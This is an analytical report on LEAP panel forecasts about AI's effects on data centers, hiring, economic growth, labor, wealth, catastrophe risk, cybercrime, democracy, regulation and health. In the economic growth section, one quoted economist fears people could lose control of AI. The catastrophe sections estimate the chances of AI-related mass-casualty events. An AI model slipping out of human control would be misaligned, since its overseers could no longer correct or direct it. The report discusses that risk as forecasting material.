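The data-center forecast covers sites with at least 100 megawatts of capacity. An increase from 36 to 92 gigawatts would mean growth of about 17% a year, and the experts' median is within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts. Among panelists who expected a building boom, some saw a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring.

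The median forecast for company value implies growth of about 7% a year, which is modest for an industry that many panelists expect to transform society. But the experts were very unsure even about 2026. The median expert gave a 25% chance that value per employee would be $13 million or less that year and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. The $21 million figure is above their median for 2030.

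All three groups gave only a 5% chance that, by the end of 2027, there would be three companies valued at $10 billion or more with no more than five full-time employees each. Such a company would be worth at least $2 billion per employee, about 100 times the average that the median expert expects at top AI companies in 2030. Both forecasts can be right, because a few extreme cases barely move an average, and investors may pay a great deal for a handful of famous founders. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has predicted ten-person companies worth $1 billion "pretty soon", but that is a much lower bar, at $100 million per person.

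The median expert expected people with up to one year of experience to remain at about 7% of new hires through 2040, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some panelists thought companies would use AI and contractors in place of beginners, while others blamed the wider economy. The measure can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also a poor guide to the number of jobs, since the share would stay the same if companies halved their hiring of both beginners and experienced workers.

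### Whether panelists underestimate AI in general

The Forecasting Research Institute notes that in its earlier research, superforecasters and experts also underestimated progress on three other AI benchmarks, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reading. There is some evidence that forecasters have underestimated revenue growth as well. Todd's review found that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by his count the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

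However, early results are a biased sample. When a question concerns the highest score by 2030, a forecast of 14% can be proved too low within weeks, but a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the deadline. The same is true of questions about when something will first happen. Underestimates of progress therefore show up years before overestimates, and a panel that made equal numbers of both would look too cautious at first. The LiveCodeBench Pro forecast for 2026 was still wrong by a wide margin, but the first few misses shouldn't be treated as LEAP's overall record.

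The misses are also not independent. A single strong model can break records in programming, mathematics and forecasting at once, so three failed forecasts may reflect one mistake about the pace of model development. Hiring, data centers and robots depend on budgets, construction and many other things, so a panel could be too cautious about benchmarks but right, or even too optimistic, about these.

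It also isn't clear whether experts or superforecasters deserve more trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts from a 2022 FRI tournament with 169 participants, using 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. That tournament also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, so the result isn't specific to AI. Todd looked at AI alone and found that AI experts had done better than superforecasters, though both had expected slower progress than occurred. In LEAP, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both the eight-hour software tasks and ForecastBench, so their forecasts will be closer if AI reaches those milestones soon.

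## Forecasts of growth, risk and benefits under slow and rapid AI progress

In the first half of 2026, LEAP panelists also forecast how AI would affect the economy, public health and the risk of catastrophe. The answers depend heavily on how capable AI becomes, so for many of these questions FRI asked for separate forecasts under slow and rapid progress.

### Reading a conditional forecast

Panelists take the scenario as given, however unlikely they think it is. Suppose Dana and Eli both expect the economy to grow by 5% a year after rapid progress and by 2.5% otherwise. Dana gives rapid progress a 40% chance and Eli gives it 10%. Dana's overall forecast is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.5%, and Eli's is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.75%. These forecasts differ only because Dana and Eli disagree about how likely rapid progress is, and conditional questions show that they agree about growth in each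 scenario.

The difference between the slow and rapid forecasts may not be due to AI alone, because the two worlds may differ in other ways. A war that destroyed chip factories, for example, would slow AI and also hurt the economy. A panelist might think AI has no effect on growth, and expect 2.4% growth in peacetime and 0.4% after such a war. If she thinks the war happens in a quarter of slow-progress worlds and in no rapid-progress ones, her average forecasts are 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 1.9% for slow progress and 2.4% for rapid. The war accounts for the whole half-point difference. Similarly, a reckless race between countries could both speed up AI and increase danger. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios help to "partially identify" the added risk.

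The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Progress could be slow until then and very fast in the 2030s, so a forecast for 2050 or 2100 under the slow scenario still allows for extremely capable AI. This probably narrows the long-run gaps between the slow and rapid forecasts. At most one scenario will fit best, so many of these forecasts can never be scored.

The table gives the median expert's forecasts. The forecasts of US economic growth, labor force participation and wealth come from a survey in February 2026, and the rest come from Waves 9 and 10.

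| | Recent figure | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economic growth, 2050 | 2.4% | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| Growth in advanced economies, 2050 | About 2% | Not given | 5% |
| Growth in emerging and developing economies, 2050 | 4.4% | Not given | Close to 6% |
| US labor force participation, 2050 | 62.6% | 60.0% | 52.0% |
| Share of US wealth held by the richest 10%, 2050 | Not given | 75% | 81% |
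| AI catastrophe by 2030 | – | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI catastrophe by 2050 | – | 1% | 5% |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | – | 2% | 10% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI, 2031 | $21 billion | $46 billion | $70 billion |
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 | 85 | 95 |

### Economic growth

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran its survey on the economy from 9 February to 2 March 2026, dates that fit Wave 6. The survey was a shortened version of one that FRI had been running separately since October 2025. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, published in March 2026, presents the larger study, which FRI carried out with researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Yale, Stanford and elsewhere.

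In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in every group expected US growth of about 2.5% a year in 2030, somewhat above the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts. If AI progress was rapid, the median economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2050. That is below the average of about 4% during the postwar boom, as reported in Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

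LEAP's median expert, asked in Wave 10 about advanced economies as a whole, expected 5%. The February survey helps to explain the difference, because it put the study's US question to LEAP's panelists:

| Who answered | Growth in | Median for 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Economists in the March study | US | 3.5% |
| LEAP economists, February | US | 4.0% |
| All LEAP experts, February | US | 5.0% |
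| All LEAP experts, Wave 10 | Advanced economies | 5% |

Most of the gap comes from the mix of professions, since economists made up 57% of the experts in the March study but only 23% of those in the LEAP comparison. The March study's AI experts, who worked in the industry or on AI policy, expected 5.3%, far closer to LEAP's figure than to the economists'. Geography seems to explain little or none of the gap.

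The two sets of economists also differed in that LEAP's were mostly specialists in AI, while the study also invited experts on growth and prominent economists such as Nobel laureates. But only 54 LEAP economists and 64 in the study answered this question, so a half-point difference could easily be chance. Wording might also matter a little, because the study asked about average growth over five years, which smooths out booms and slumps, while FRI's Wave 10 summary refers only to annualized growth.

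The samples disagreed more about whether rapid progress would happen. The study's economists gave it a mean probability of 14% and a median of 10%, while the median among LEAP economists was 20%. Timing may explain part of the gap, because some of the study's economists answered four months before LEAP's did. The median for all LEAP experts was also 20%. The Wave 1 figure was 23%, but it was an average forecast of a panel vote, so the lower number doesn't mean experts had become more skeptical.

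Forecasts also varied widely around the median of 5%. A quarter of LEAP's experts forecast US growth of 10% or more in 2050 under rapid progress, and another quarter forecast 3.5% or less. The March study attributed most of the disagreement among its experts to different beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Many of its respondents expected AI to raise productivity but thought it would take time to spread. One economist wrote, "Power plants and robots need to be built first." Another feared that people could lose control of AI, in which case growth might fall to zero.

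The median expert in Wave 10 expected growth of close to 6% in emerging and developing economies after rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) describes a sharp asymmetry, with most of the gains going to richer countries. How sharp it looks depends on the baseline. Growth of 6% is no higher than emerging and developing economies achieved in the 2000s, but it is 1.6 points above their 2025 rate. Advanced economies would gain about 3 points. FRI's summary gives no slow-progress figures for either group, though these would be the natural comparison.

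Some panelists argued that AI would block the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs such as farming into more productive ones. Robots could also bring manufacturing back to rich countries. Still, the median expert gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach at least 11% in poorer economies, and the same chance that it would reach at least 10% in richer ones.

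### Work and wealth

The labor force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. LEAP's experts expected it to fall even without rapid AI progress, and demographic change such as an aging population probably explains much of the expected decline. Under rapid progress, they expected a rate of 59% in 2030 and 52% in 2050, the latter eight percentage points below their slow-progress forecast for that year.

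Computer scientists were the most pessimistic, with a median forecast of 50% labor force participation in 2050, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less. The median member of the public expected 60% under either scenario. In the March study, the median expert expected 55%, and the paper attributes about half of the decline from today's level, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. The measure misses people who lose their jobs and keep looking, because they still count as part of the labor force. A fall in participation therefore suggests that people have either given up on work or no longer need it.

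Experts also expected rapid progress to concentrate wealth. Superforecasters expected a much smaller effect: their median forecasts for the richest tenth's share of wealth were 72% under slow progress and 75.5% under rapid progress.

### Catastrophes

In Wave 9, a catastrophe was defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people today) within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI-related catastrophe is roughly five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow progress. The forecasts for 2050 (5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow) and 2100 (10% and 2%) fit that ratio, but for 2030 (1% and 0.08%) the ratio is 12.5.

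The 2030 ratio deserves the least weight. People are poor at telling a 1 in 1,250 chance from a 1 in 500 chance, and the ratio changes a great deal depending on which they choose. The question is also strange, because the rapid scenario has robots fixing the plumbing in any home in the world by the end of 2030, which would be unlikely in a world that had just lost a tenth of its people.

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society and policymakers less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the death toll would reach 800 million. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into adopting protective rules.

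Panelists also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Under rapid progress, the median expert put it at 15%, compared with 10% for an AI-related catastrophe. FRI divided each person's AI risk by their total risk, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Panelists who gave AI a large share thought it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial risks in their own right.

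Part of this may reflect differences in what panelists count as a catastrophe caused by AI. If someone used a chatbot to help design a pandemic virus, one panelist could attribute the catastrophe to AI and another to biology. FRI's summary leaves the definition unclear, describing the catastrophe as "directly caused by AI" in one place and "AI-related" in others. The two-thirds share is therefore less reliable than the forecast of total risk.

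### Smaller disasters and cybercrime

Panelists thought a smaller disaster was far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%. This question did not specify slow or rapid AI progress. The public's low figure is surprising, because in Wave 8 the public was least likely to expect AI to be good for the country. The public may worry more about jobs and relationships than about accidents.

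Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. Someone who held both median expert views would put the overall chance by 2035 at 31% (0.62 × 0.5). Panelists most often pictured AI causing errors in critical infrastructure, or a cyberattack. The next most common scenario involved military systems, followed by transportation accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

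The median expert expected reported cybercrime losses in 2031 to be 52% higher under rapid AI progress than under slow progress. Many panelists cited deepfakes, automated targeting and personalized scam messages. Those with high forecasts argued that AI favors attackers because old software and human habits are hard to fix.

But even under rapid progress, with AI that outperforms the best human workers, experts expected cybercrime losses to grow more slowly than they had recently. Rising from $21 billion in 2025 to the rapid forecast of $70 billion in 2031 takes growth of about 22% a year, and the slow forecast takes about 14%. Losses had recently been growing by 27% a year. At that rate they would reach $88 billion in 2031, close to the $93 billion that experts gave only a one-in-four chance of reaching under rapid progress.

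### Democracy and government limits on AI

Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. Without assuming any particular pace of AI progress, experts and superforecasters expected about the same number in 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that four or more of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian, and a 5% chance that five or more would be.

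The Forecasting Research Institute interprets four or more authoritarian states among the ten largest economies as two of today's eight democracies in that group becoming authoritarian. But if the question counts whichever economies are the ten largest in 2040, an authoritarian newcomer could raise the total even if no democracy became authoritarian. Panelists with high forecasts argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. They also thought that rapid progress makes politics less predictable in general, and that because the group starts with eight democracies and two authoritarian states, most surprises would be shifts toward authoritarianism.

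In Wave 9, experts also forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Those who expected a restriction early took Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They saw the powers due to take effect in August 2026 under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act as the first plausible trigger. Those who expected a restriction late thought companies' own restraint would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release.

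On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. FRI decided that this export-control directive didn't count, because the question requires a restriction on release itself and Anthropic had already released both models. A company voluntarily holding back a model wouldn't count either. The directive partly supports both camps, because it shows a government willing to cut off access to a leading model but came after release, as the late camp would have expected. FRI said it would watch for government action on GPT-5.6 and related models.

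### Health

The median expert in Wave 10 expected deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to fall by 34% between 2023 and 2050 under slow progress, and by 80% under rapid progress. The difference is more than a million deaths a year. Superforecasters and the public expected smaller differences.

Many panelists doubted that new treatments would help much in the near term, since most deaths from these diseases result from poverty and weak health systems. Several others replied that AI could reduce poverty. That is hard to reconcile with the growth forecasts, in which poorer countries gain relatively little. If both median forecasts are right, better medicine, cheaper care or foreign aid would have to account for most of the lives saved.

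The forecasts have US life expectancy rising by six years between 2023 and 2100 under slow AI progress and by 16 under rapid progress. It rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023, an equally long period. The slow forecast is less than half of that earlier gain, and the rapid forecast is only slightly above it, even though the rapid scenario assumes AI that can do years of research in days and design cancer cures for individual patients.

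Panelists disagreed mostly about who would benefit. Many expected the rich to gain the most, while optimists thought AI would address the leading causes of death in ways most Americans could afford. Others argued that the US could raise life expectancy a lot just by catching up with Monaco and San Marino, where people already live much longer.

### The value of AI and life satisfaction

Economists sometimes value a free or cheap service by asking how much people would have to be paid to give it up. In Wave 10, respondents forecast the average amount that US chatbot users would want for a month without AI. The median forecast for 2026 was about $450, or $5,400 a year, among both experts and superforecasters. Experiments in 2019 put the yearly value of search engines at $17,530, email at $8,414 and digital maps at $3,648, though the Forecasting Research Institute cautions that differences in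 method rule out a direct comparison. Under rapid AI progress, both groups expected the amount to be $1,500 a month by 2030.

A few heavy users can greatly raise such an average. If 95 users wanted $100 each and five wanted $7,100, the average would be $450, although 95% of users would accept $100. Panelists with high forecasts expected there to be more heavy users, while those with low forecasts thought that casual newcomers would lower the average.

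Forecasts of life satisfaction differed little between scenarios. The Gallup World Poll asks people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the average was 5.44 in 2025. Most groups expected an average of about 5.5 or 5.6 in 2040 under every scenario, and no group's median forecast exceeded 6.1. Panelists noted that the 2008 financial crisis, COVID-19 and recent inflation had hardly changed the score. Some also expected the wealth created by AI to reach too few people, or feared a "crisis in human purpose".

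FRI's headline for Wave 10 was that rapid AI progress could bring "Health and Wealth Without Happiness". The forecasts support this less firmly than the headline suggests, partly because the satisfaction forecasts end in 2040, while the large gains in health and growth are forecast for 2050 and 2100. The poll also measures how people judge their lives, not how happy they feel from day to day. If AI raises people's standards for a good life, they could live longer and better and still rate their lives at 5.5.
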